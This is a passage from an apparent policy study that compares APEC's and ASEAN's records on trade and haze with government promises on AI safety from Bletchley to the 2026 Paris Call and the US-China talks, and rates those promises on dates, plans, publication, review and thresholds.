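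| They keep their bargaining position for trade talks | Met | Met, as WTO ceilings stayed put | Not met, with a new round due |
| They can avoid sensitive sectors and trading partners | Met | Mostly met, as members chose the goods | Not met |
| They expect benefits to exceed costs | Met | Met for most | Not met, as the government saw it |
| They have the capacity | Partly met in poorer members | Met for most | Met |
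| They can treat all trading partners alike, or WTO rules do not require it | Met | Met | Met |

PECC's conditions fit these cases well, but the fit is partly guaranteed. PECC wrote them after EVSL had failed and the customs work had succeeded, so neither case is an independent test. The environmental goods list and the privacy rules came later. The conditions would have predicted the success of the goods list quite well, including the lenient terms that made it possible. They also fit the privacy rules, which many members had neither the capacity nor much reason to join.

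Mutual recognition is a harder case. It fails the conditions of capacity and reciprocity, although it threatens no protected industry and gives away no bargaining position. A government gains little by accepting foreign tests if no other government accepts its own.

One weakness of the list is that "perceived benefits exceed perceived costs" means little more than that governments will act when they want to, so any failure is easy to explain afterwards. The requirements about reciprocity, bargaining position and sensitive sectors are more useful because one can check them in advance. All three were clearly missing for Japan by the time ministers met at Kuching.

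Of the three kinds of AI safety standard, a shared measurement method comes closest to meeting these conditions. The main obstacles are that some tests are secret and few governments have staff who can test frontier models. Minimum safeguards meet the conditions only where they benefit the country that adopts them or cost developers little. In those cases, governments could follow the example of the environmental goods list and promise a precise, modest minimum by a fixed date, which would mostly affect the stragglers. Costlier safeguards need reciprocity, which APEC could not secure for wood and fish. A limit on development fails almost every condition for the few countries able to build frontier models. Offering all three as one package would also be risky, because a government that refused the limit might bring down the agreement on testing too.

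## What ASEAN's consensus rules do to compliance

Unlike APEC's members, who avoided legal duties, ASEAN's members have accepted many, in treaties on trade, smoke pollution, nuclear weapons and other subjects, but they rarely enforce them against one another. Their record helps to separate the effect of a legal duty from the effect of expecting somebody to act on a breach.

### Consultation, consensus and non-interference

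Under what diplomats call the "ASEAN Way", officials consult one another privately until no government firmly opposes a proposal, and they soften or drop it if firm opposition remains. Rodolfo Severino, a former ASEAN secretary-general, explained that a proposal can pass without every government's support if enough members back it and the doubters don't object strongly enough to block it. A government that does object strongly can block almost anything. In July 2012 the foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint statement for the first time in 45 years, because Cambodia, in the chair, would not accept wording on the South China Sea that the Philippines and Vietnam wanted.

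The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* turned these habits into law. Article 20 makes consultation and consensus the basic principle for decisions. If consensus fails, the leaders' summit may decide how to proceed. Article 2 commits members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs. A serious breach goes to the summit, where the accused government has a seat and other members may have to justify raising its domestic conduct. In 2006 a panel of senior figures advising on the Charter recommended that leaders be able to suspend a member's rights, but the leaders left that out, and the Charter specifies no penalty.

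Members have still occasionally punished one another. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, the leaders agreed a five-point plan with its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, that began with an end to the violence. The army kept fighting, and that October the other governments barred him from their summit. They later gave Myanmar's 2026 turn in the chair to the Philippines. So the consensus rule does not give an offender an absolute veto, at least over who attends meetings. But the generals lost only prestige from these penalties, and the war continued.

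Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter allows members that are ready to carry out a commitment before the others, under a formula called "ASEAN minus X", where X is the number of members that are not ready. The formula applies only to economic commitments, and all members must first agree to use it. A few governments that wanted joint rules on testing AI models could use it only if those rules were part of an economic agreement, though they could always sign something among themselves outside ASEAN.

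### A dispute procedure that nobody uses

On paper, ASEAN's economic treaties are about as enforceable as the WTO's. Under a 2004 protocol, a government that thinks another has broken an economic agreement can ask for a panel of experts, and the panel goes ahead unless all members, including the complainant, agree to stop it. The loser can appeal. If it still does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits. This consensus rule favours the complainant. The Charter allows it because Article 20 lets particular treaties set other ways of deciding.

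There is no public record of any member taking a case to a panel under this protocol or its 1996 predecessor. ASEAN governments have sued one another at the WTO. The first dispute filed there, in January 1995, was Singapore's complaint about Malaysian restrictions on imported plastics. In 2008 the Philippines complained about Thailand's treatment of Philippine cigarettes, and won. They probably chose the WTO partly because it had experienced staff and a body of past rulings. A government may also find it less awkward to sue a neighbour in Geneva than in front of the other ASEAN members.

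Whatever the reason, members' unwillingness to use the dispute settlement procedure is a bigger problem than any gap in the procedure itself. ASEAN's trade agreements score well on obligation, precision and even delegation on the scale that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues use for legal arrangements, but members have not brought disputes to the bodies given authority to settle them.

### The free trade area

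The ASEAN Free Trade Area is the best case for the view that treaties can work without lawsuits. Six members signed the agreement on 28 January 1992 and promised to cut tariffs on one another's goods to between 0 and 5 percent within 15 years. Tariffs above 20 percent had to fall to 20 within five to eight years, and then to 5 or less within another seven years. An importer facing a 40 percent tariff on bicycles could therefore check whether it had fallen to 20 by the eighth year, while the Bogor Goals had no interim figure to check. Governments could still leave much of the cutting until late in the period and exclude some products, temporarily or permanently.

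The members then brought the deadline forward twice, from 2008 to 2003 and again to 2002, and largely met it. The six governments' average tariff within the scheme fell from 12.8 percent in 1993 to about 1.5 percent by the mid-2000s. By 2010 they had abolished tariffs on about 99 percent of products. Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia joined later, were given more time, and had made most of the same cuts by 2015.

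Malaysia was the most conspicuous exception. It was due to bring cars into the scheme in 2000 but wanted to protect Proton, its national carmaker. Thailand, which exports cars, objected. The members negotiated a protocol that let a government delay its cuts if it was willing to discuss compensation, and Malaysia delayed until 2005. It also raised excise duties on cars while lowering import duties, which kept cars expensive. In 2007 the members signed another protocol to give rice and sugar special treatment. In both cases they changed the rule to accommodate a government that could not keep it, so a count of broken promises would understate how far members departed from the original deal.

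The treaty may not explain all of this. All the signatories wanted foreign investment, which they feared would go to China, and they were lowering their tariffs on goods from everywhere. But one comparison favours the treaty. In 2019, 25 years after Bogor, Thailand's standard tariff still averaged 10.2 percent, although it had been charging its ASEAN neighbours almost nothing for nine years. Thailand cut tariffs much further under a reciprocal treaty with fixed numbers than under APEC's voluntary method. This does not show that legal form made the difference, because reciprocity could account for all of it, or Thailand may simply have found Malaysian goods easier to accept than Chinese ones.

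The effect on trade was smaller than the effect on tariffs. To get the lower rate, exporters had to prove that at least 40 percent of a product's value came from ASEAN countries, and many did not bother when normal tariffs were already low. Trade among members has stayed at roughly a fifth to a quarter of their total trade since the 1990s.

### The scorecard

In 2007 ASEAN's leaders adopted a blueprint for creating an ASEAN Economic Community, a single market for goods, services, investment and skilled workers, by the end of 2015. Each government reported to the ASEAN Secretariat which measures it had carried out, and the Secretariat published the results in a scorecard, mostly as regional totals.

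In 2012, ASEAN's score for measures due by the end of 2011 was 67.5 percent. By October 2015, members had carried out 486 of the full list of 611 measures, or 79.5 percent. The headline figure was 92.7 percent because it covered only the 506 priority measures, of which members had carried out 469. On these figures, they had finished only 17 of the 105 measures outside the priority list.

The bigger problem was that a government could get credit for signing or ratifying an agreement before it changed anything for traders. Members have signed arrangements to recognise one another's engineers, nurses and other professionals, for example, but few people have used them to work abroad, partly because countries kept their own licensing rules. In 2005 the members also agreed to link their customs systems through an "ASEAN Single Window", so that traders could file documents electronically. The older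 members were due to have their systems running by 2008, but five countries began exchanging certificates routinely only in 2018, and all ten had joined by 2020. That agreement was also binding, but no member brought a case against the late ones before a dispute panel.

Outside assessments were much less favorable than the headline completion rate of 92.7 percent. The Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) and the UN's trade agency counted 1,634 non-tariff measures in ASEAN countries in 2000 and 5,975 in 2015, while average tariffs roughly halved. As with APEC's counts, many of these measures are ordinary food and safety rules, so the rise does not prove that protection increased. It does show that the completion rate was a poor measure of the costs exporters still faced.

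A scorecard like this could easily mislead people about AI. A government could truthfully report that it had set up a safety body, adopted guidelines and held workshops, while developers went on releasing models as before.

### The haze agreement

In dry years, smoke from fires in Indonesia covers much of Singapore and Malaysia. Companies and farmers light many of the fires to clear land for oil palm and pulpwood, and drained peat can burn underground for weeks. The people abroad who breathe the smoke are mostly not the ones who save money by burning, so the haze is a closer analogy to a dangerous AI release than a tariff is.

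After disastrous fires in 1997 and 1998, the members signed the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution in June 2002. The binding treaty took effect in November 2003, once six members had ratified it. Indonesia, where most of the smoke began, was the last of the ten members then in ASEAN to ratify. Its parliament approved the treaty in September 2014, and it became a party in January 2015. In June 2013, while Indonesia was still not bound by the treaty, Singapore's air pollution index reached a record 401, on a scale where anything above 300 is hazardous, and Indonesia's president apologised.

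Large fires continued after Indonesia joined. In the second half of 2015, a severe drought year, about 2.6 million hectares burned there, and the World Bank estimated the cost to the country at $16 billion. About 1.6 million hectares burned in 2019 and about 1.2 million in 2023. ASEAN had meanwhile adopted a roadmap for a region free of haze by 2020.

The treaty demands so little that it is hard to say Indonesia broke it. Parties must take measures to prevent and control fires, monitor them, and respond promptly when a neighbour asks for information. The treaty sets no limit on smoke and requires no compensation. A country may send firefighters to a neighbour only if the neighbour requests or accepts them, and the parties settle disputes "amicably", by consultation or negotiation. The agreement is shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, yet Indonesia, its most important member, stayed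 out for over a decade.

Singapore's parliament passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act in August 2014, a month before Indonesia's parliament approved the ASEAN haze treaty. The act lets Singapore fine any company, wherever it operates, up to S$100,000 a day for causing haze in Singapore, to a maximum of S$2 million. People harmed by the smoke can also sue. If a fire burns on a company's land while the wind is blowing towards Singapore, the court presumes the company is responsible. In 2015 the authorities sent legal notices to several Indonesian companies, and Indonesia protested. There is no public record of a conviction under the act. Investigators need evidence from Indonesian land, and Indonesia has little reason to help a foreign prosecutor.

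Singapore's act is unilateral, and it addresses the treaty's weakness by penalizing people who profit from burning. A government worried about foreign AI models could use a similar law against developers that sell to its citizens. It would work best against companies with staff or money in the country, and hardly at all against someone who publishes a model's weights from elsewhere.

### Slow norms or empty process

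Scholars draw opposite lessons from ASEAN's record. Amitav Acharya, the leading constructivist writer on ASEAN, argues in *Constructing a Security Community in Southeast Asia* (2001) that its norms gradually changed how governments understood their own interests. Constructivists think states form their interests partly through dealing with one another. Indonesia and Malaysia were in an armed conflict in the mid-1960s, but after decades of meetings, war between them had come to seem far-fetched. On this view, the unused dispute procedure is not a sign of failure, because governments comply to remain members in good standing and treaties tend to record existing habits.

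David Martin Jones and Michael L.R. Smith argue in *Making Process, Not Progress* (2007) that ASEAN's members hold meetings and issue declarations instead of solving problems, and that the norm of non-interference mainly protects governments from scrutiny. They think scholars who find a community in the region have taken the official rhetoric at face value.

The free trade area does not settle the argument, because members wanted the investment it might bring. The two readings differ on cases where following the norm goes against a member's interests and nobody outside ASEAN is pressing it to comply. If Acharya is right, members' conduct in such cases should slowly improve, and officials should cite ASEAN's rules in private as well as in speeches. If Jones and Smith are right, members should sign more agreements but keep acting on their interests.

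Haze is a reasonable test. One would compare the area burned in equally dry years before and after Indonesia joined the haze treaty, and look for references to the treaty in the files of the ministries that grant land and prosecute burners. The fall in area burned from 2015 to 2023 is weaker evidence for Acharya than it first appears, because the 2015 drought was worse. Indonesia's response also looks more like self-interest, since it created a peat restoration agency in January 2016, after its own people had suffered most from the smoke and its economy had lost billions.

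Border wars are a harsher test. Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025 before their leaders accepted a ceasefire at talks in Malaysia, which held the ASEAN chair. Acharya's side can cite Malaysia's role as host, while Jones and Smith's side can cite President Trump's earlier threat to withhold trade deals from both countries and the return of fighting in December.

The trade and haze cases fit a simpler explanation than either. Members kept promises that were precise, easy to check and good for them, and avoided making burdensome ones. Because agreements need consensus, the most reluctant government can weaken the text, get extra time or stay out before anyone signs, so outright breaches are rare and there is little to take to a panel. This suggests that members would probably comply well with an ASEAN standard on AI safety, but that it would require little change from them.

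### What ASEAN has adopted on AI

| Instrument | Date | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Voluntary |
| Expanded Guide, on generative AI | January 2025 | Voluntary |
| Declaration on the AI Safety Network | October 2025 | Voluntary |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed November 2026 | Binding once in force, due in May 2027 |
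| Vietnam's AI law | In force March 2026 | Binding in Vietnam only |

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide in Singapore. It is mainly for companies that build or use AI systems, and sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability. Its most practical part helps a company decide how much control a person should have over a system, based on how likely the system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. For example, a shop could let software recommend bicycles unsupervised, but a hospital should have a doctor make the final diagnosis. Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent a draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and that the approach was much lighter than the European Union's.

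The Expanded Guide covers generative AI and adds recommendations on testing, incident reporting, labelling the origin of content, and safety research. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), called the original Guide a "baseline standard" and said ministers had approved a Responsible AI Roadmap along with the expanded version. But no developer has to meet this baseline before releasing a model. Neither guide sets common tests or scores, and neither limits development.

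The AI Safety Network is at an earlier stage. The leaders' declaration on it is dated 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025), and Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) describes the network as voluntary. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists its planned work as training, research and sharing good practice. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration again, and Malaysia's minister said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026) called the network "established in 2025", while ASEAN's own account of the secretary-general's remarks that week described it as being established "this year". On the scorecard,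 too, a signed declaration could pass for a working institution.

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement is the only binding ASEAN text discussed here. Ministers signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reported that it sets common rules on digital trade, data, payments, cybersecurity and AI, and takes effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. Some members must ratify it first, and a Philippine official told BusinessWorld that her country is one of them.

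Even a binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) may do little to constrain AI. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) lists AI under "cooperation on emerging topics", which aims to set up ways for regulators to work together. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* had urged governments to put AI commitments into the agreement, and noted that only six members had explicit AI strategies. If the signed text follows the negotiating framework, members will be legally required only to cooperate on AI rules, and developers' duties will not change.

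The agreement does bring AI into an economic treaty that lets members move at different speeds. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that ASEAN would not have to progress "at the slowest member". Members ready to share test results could perhaps use this flexibility to start, and let others join later. Agreement on data may be harder. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* points out that some members want data to flow freely across borders, while others want to keep it within their own borders or give their officials access to it.

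There is little evidence that the Guide has changed any member's rules. Influence mostly ran from member policy to the Guide. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, and the ASEAN Guide uses the same four-part structure and the same method for judging human involvement. The Expanded Guide follows the nine headings of Singapore's May 2024 framework for generative AI. A regional text modelled on one member's policy could still influence the other ten, but showing this would require evidence that a government had adopted something it had not already planned.

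Vietnam, the first ASEAN member with a comprehensive AI law, looked outside the bloc for its model. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) places the law in the tradition that the EU began, which sorts systems by the harm they could do and imposes stricter duties, such as documentation, testing and human oversight, on the riskier ones. Two days before the law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked the Vietnamese government for an 18-month moratorium. The law took effect on time, but it gives existing systems a year to comply, or 18 months if they are used in health, education or finance. It made ASEAN's recommendations legally binding and went well beyond them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites ASEAN's work as a sign that regions are developing their own AI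 frameworks, but Vietnam's choice shows that the European model still has a strong influence.

It would be a better test of the Guide if a member with no AI policy in 2024, such as Laos or Cambodia, adopted its provisions and explained why. We would still learn little about frontier AI, because no ASEAN member is a leading developer of it and the Guide's advice is mostly for companies that use systems developed elsewhere.

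Singapore seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about how far ASEAN can go. Its plans for chairing ASEAN in 2027 centre on wider use of AI and easier data flows (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). It took AI safety to the UN General Assembly instead, where its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a global treaty and new institutions on 26 September 2026 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

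## What governments have promised on AI safety without binding themselves

In the ASEAN countries whose governments wrote guides on AI, companies mostly use frontier models rather than build them. Governments of countries where companies build these models have also made promises, nearly all since the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The third premise in the case for the voluntary method is that governments and companies are keeping their promises on AI. Testing this premise for governments requires knowing what would count as a broken promise.

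APEC's trade commitments suggest four features to look for in AI safety promises: a shared goal with a date, a plan that each government writes for itself, publication of the plans, and review by others. For AI, a safety threshold also matters, meaning a measured level of ability or risk at which somebody has to act. A government that has accepted none of these can hardly fall short of its promise, so the promise means little.

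### Four summits

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They warned of catastrophic harm and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop "respective risk-based policies across our countries", and to meet again. Letting each country develop its own policies fits concerted unilateralism, but the signers set no end point or date, and nobody had to publish a policy. They also supported an international scientific report on AI risks. A panel led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio delivered an interim version within seven months of the declaration and a full one in January 2025.

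Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further in Seoul in May 2024, saying they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model meaningfully helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. No other large group of governments has set a target date for work on safety thresholds. China attended but did not sign.

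Governments agreed on no thresholds at the French summit in February 2025. About 60 signers, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that dealt with access, jobs and energy use as much as safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. The ministers in Seoul had promised only to work towards proposals, so the lack of thresholds is hard to call a breach, but it is not much of a success for voluntary commitments.

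In February 2026 more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, and this time the United States, Britain and China all joined. Most of the declaration concerned wider access to AI, skills and economic growth. On security, the signers favoured voluntary measures led by industry. The American delegation repeated at the summit that it rejected global governance of AI.

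Participation nearly tripled in a little over two years, while the promises on safety became vaguer. One explanation, based on Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's idea of depth, is that governments got more signatures by asking less of each signer. Another is that the hosts had different interests. Britain had called a meeting about catastrophic risk, while France and India wanted to talk about investment and development. Probably both played a part.

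### Joint tests and company questionnaires

At the Seoul summit, governments also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China has never been a member.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, which tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download from Meta. They checked its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a text it was given. They mainly wanted to learn how to test together, since teams that set up the same model slightly differently can get different scores. In a second exercise, led by Singapore, members tested whether two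 downloadable models refused harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English, and found the safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. A third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, for leaks of private information, fraud and hacking.

Members cooperated on a shared measurement method without a treaty. This fits the coordination game described earlier, including its limits. They could compare how a model behaves in Malay without revealing secret tests of models' biological weapons capabilities. Britain and the United States worked as a pair on more sensitive tests, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before the companies released them.

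In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety" but fairly describes the work. Members compare ways of measuring models, and none has agreed to act if a model scores badly.

In October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, endorsed a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI as part of the group's Hiroshima process. Under the code, developers should, for example, test models before release, publicly report the models' limits, share information about incidents and protect model weights from theft. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting system in which companies answer a common questionnaire about these actions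 and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations had taken part by that spring.

The OECD's reporting format resembles APEC's Individual Action Plans. Every participant writes and publishes its own report under the same headings, so readers can compare them. The format also has the same weakness, because the OECD does not audit the answers and a company that describes its testing in a few general phrases appears beside one that gives results.

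The governments that wrote the code, however, do not fill in a questionnaire. Each G7 government could report every year which models its institute had tested, how much it had spent, which safeguards it required and what it planned to do next, and the others could send in questions. This would be an Individual Action Plan for AI safety, which no group of governments has yet adopted.

### The Paris Call

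On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a new declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list omits one of the ten companies, the Japanese firm Sakana AI, without giving a reason.

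*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the call but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

The Paris Call is more specific than any of the four summit declarations. Signers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers acknowledge the risk that users may strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but do not say what they will do about it.

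Many of these promises could be checked. In a year, for example, someone could look for the repository or for a whistleblower channel in Helsinki. But the signers set no dates and arranged no review. Outside testing applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth.

The Élysée and Dutch copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) call for quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The same sentence in the Canadian copy does not include verification. None of the commitments that follow describes a way for one government to check on another.

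The closest the declaration comes to a threshold is its signers' commitment to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. This leaves each government to choose its own standard, as APEC's members did with tariffs. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have therefore promised to follow American standards, but the American government did not sign the declaration and has no commitment to write any.

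### APEC applies its trade machinery to AI

APEC has advantages as a forum for AI safety. Its members include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. Its leaders meet every year, and its officials have run plans and reviews for three decades.

APEC leaders adopted the *APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026–2030)* at their 2025 summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. The initiative reuses much of the old design. It encourages each member to voluntarily review its own "AI readiness". Two APEC working groups, on the digital economy and on telecommunications, will examine progress together every year, hold a final review in 2030, and report to senior officials. Members keep their "different approaches to their respective AI policies".

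The leaders used these arrangements to promote the adoption of AI. Their three objectives are economic growth through innovation, wider participation, and investment in infrastructure such as data centres and power grids. The actions include training civil servants, helping small businesses use AI, teaching digital skills and sharing policies that encourage investment. South Korea will pay for a regional centre to support this work. The leaders wanted AI to be secure, reliable and trustworthy, but the word "safety" does not appear in the programme.

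Even judged by its own aims, the AI Initiative is less demanding than the Osaka agenda was. The Bogor Goals had deadlines and at least a rough idea of the end state, whereas 2030 is only the date of the initiative's final review. The voluntary reviews are meant to help each member understand its own position and choose priorities, and the leaders did not ask members to publish them or let an outside expert question their officials. A government that taught 10,000 clerks to use a chatbot and reported this to the working groups would have done what the leaders encouraged, without any discussion of whether the country's developers test frontier models before release.

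Ministers returned to the subject in Chengdu in July 2026, when their statement acknowledged the risk of "deliberate misuse of AI" alongside data breaches and online scams (APEC, 2026). They wrote more about scams than about AI misuse, and called for cooperation and the exchange of best practices on both. They also encouraged governments to support open-source models with "strong security assurance", but did not define the term. This is the closest APEC has come to a safeguard for models that anyone can download.

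The next day, a separate forum on AI produced APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). Members endorsed the "secure development and deployment" of AI and promised more policy dialogues. The statement "encouraged" them to "consider" policies that address risks, which they could do without adopting any.

The leaders met in Shenzhen that November. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, told reporters that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI-related issues, including safe deployment, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The texts the leaders approved contain little of this. APEC (2026) issued their main statement, the Shenzhen Outlook, on 19 November. In the official English version, the term "AI" appears in the innovation section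 only in the title of the 2025 programme. The leaders encouraged members to address the misuse of "digital and emerging technologies".

The Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), has "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" where the English has "digital and emerging technologies". The Chinese wording is close to what the ministers had written in Chengdu. The difference may come from American preferences about vocabulary. In September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The leaders have not settled on a name for the technology in both languages, and they are some way from agreeing on a test for it.

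China may have wanted APEC to promise more on AI safety than it did. EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), written before the leaders met, described a proposed APEC statement that linked wider use of AI with safeguards. The technology statement the leaders endorsed, which APEC (2026) published the following day, is about jobs and skills. It mentions safety once, in the phrase "occupational safety and health". The working group on human resources will carry out the statement.

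Some scholars think APEC's approach is a strength. *Beyond western paradigms* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett Institute, was written before the AI Initiative existed and drew on 72 APEC documents and press releases from 2015 to late 2024. It described how APEC's focus moved from worries about jobs, to exploring regional rules, to practical projects such as using AI to scan shipping containers. It called this "cooperative implementation" and argued that a region with such varied political systems learns more from trying things out together than from adopting abstract principles. It also treated training as a form of governance, because a country without skilled officials cannot enforce rules.

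The point about training is sound and applies directly to safety. Few APEC members could test a frontier model today, and sharing results would help those that can't. But the study's evidence comes from what APEC wrote about itself, which can show how officials' ideas changed but not whether any government acted differently. Its examples also involve governments using AI, not restraining AI developers.

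Yamazawa's "no name, no shame" complaint about the trade plans applies here too, because members are likewise asked in the AI reviews what they are doing, not what they have left undone. Work on AI standards has also started slowly, although standards work went comparatively well in APEC's trade agenda. More than 100 officials and experts met in Incheon in August 2025 to promote convergence on standards, and APEC (2025) reported training, shared practices and discussion, but no agreed standard.

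### What Trump and Xi wrote down

Any limit on AI development would depend mainly on the United States and China. Their presidents discussed AI at summits in September and November 2026, but nearly everything known about what they agreed comes from officials' remarks, so it is easy to misunderstand.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" and Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). American officials then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. Reports differ on how firm this was. CBS News reported an agreement to set up the channel, but Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported only an agreement to discuss one and quoted the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific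 new AI developments".

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Trump said afterwards that they agreed some guardrails were needed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", while the columnist Catherine Thorbecke calls them "joint guardrails" in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A minimum that each country sets for itself differs from a rule that both apply together, and no published text shows which they meant. The same day, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), a headline that reflects how far apart the two men still were in public.

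A day later Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer once approved the software.

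The two governments have done better than this before. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, also around an APEC summit, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement was not binding and covered only one narrow use of AI, but either government could later quote it back to the other, which is the least that peer pressure requires.

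### The promises compared

The table sets each promise against the features of APEC's trade plans, with the Bogor Goals at the top for comparison.

| Promise | Shared goal with a date | Plan by each government | Publication | Review | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogor Goals, 1994 | Yes, 2010 and 2020 | Yes | Yes | Members and outside experts | Not relevant |
| Bletchley, 2023 | No | Separate policies, no plan | No | None beyond later summits | No |
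| Hiroshima code, 2023 | No | No, companies report | Yes, through the OECD | No audit | No |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Only for proposals on thresholds | No | No | No | Intended, never agreed |
| Institute network, 2024 | No | No | Joint test results | Of models, not governments | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| APEC AI Initiative, 2025 | Final review in 2030, no target | Voluntary self-review | Not required | Yearly, by officials | No |
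| New Delhi, February 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | Test findings promised, no date | No | Left to national authorities |
| US–China talks, 2026 | No | No | Mostly spoken | No | No |

Only the APEC programme has nearly all the procedural parts of concerted unilateralism, and safety is not one of its objectives. The instruments that do address safety have almost none of those parts. Governments have not tried publishing their own safety plans and letting others review them, so APEC's method has not been properly tested on AI safety and nobody knows how well it would work. Supporters could reasonably say this is a reason to try it. Sceptics could reply that governments have already had three years, many meetings and a model to copy.

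### What governments did afterwards

Most of the declarations can't be broken, so what signers did is more informative. Several founded AI safety institutes. Japan opened one in February 2024, three months after Bletchley. South Korea and Canada followed in November 2024, Canada with a budget of C$50 million over five years. The summits probably contributed to these three, since governments that had just promised to cooperate on testing needed an organization to do it. They contributed less to Britain's institute, which grew out of a taskforce the government had already committed £100 million to in April 2023.

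Creating an AI safety institute is also a fairly easy promise to keep. An institute costs little relative to government budgets, gives the country its own experts and imposes nothing on developers. Canada would benefit from having one even if Japan closed its own. Creating these institutes is therefore evidence that governments keep inexpensive commitments that benefit them domestically, as APEC's experience with customs procedures had already suggested.

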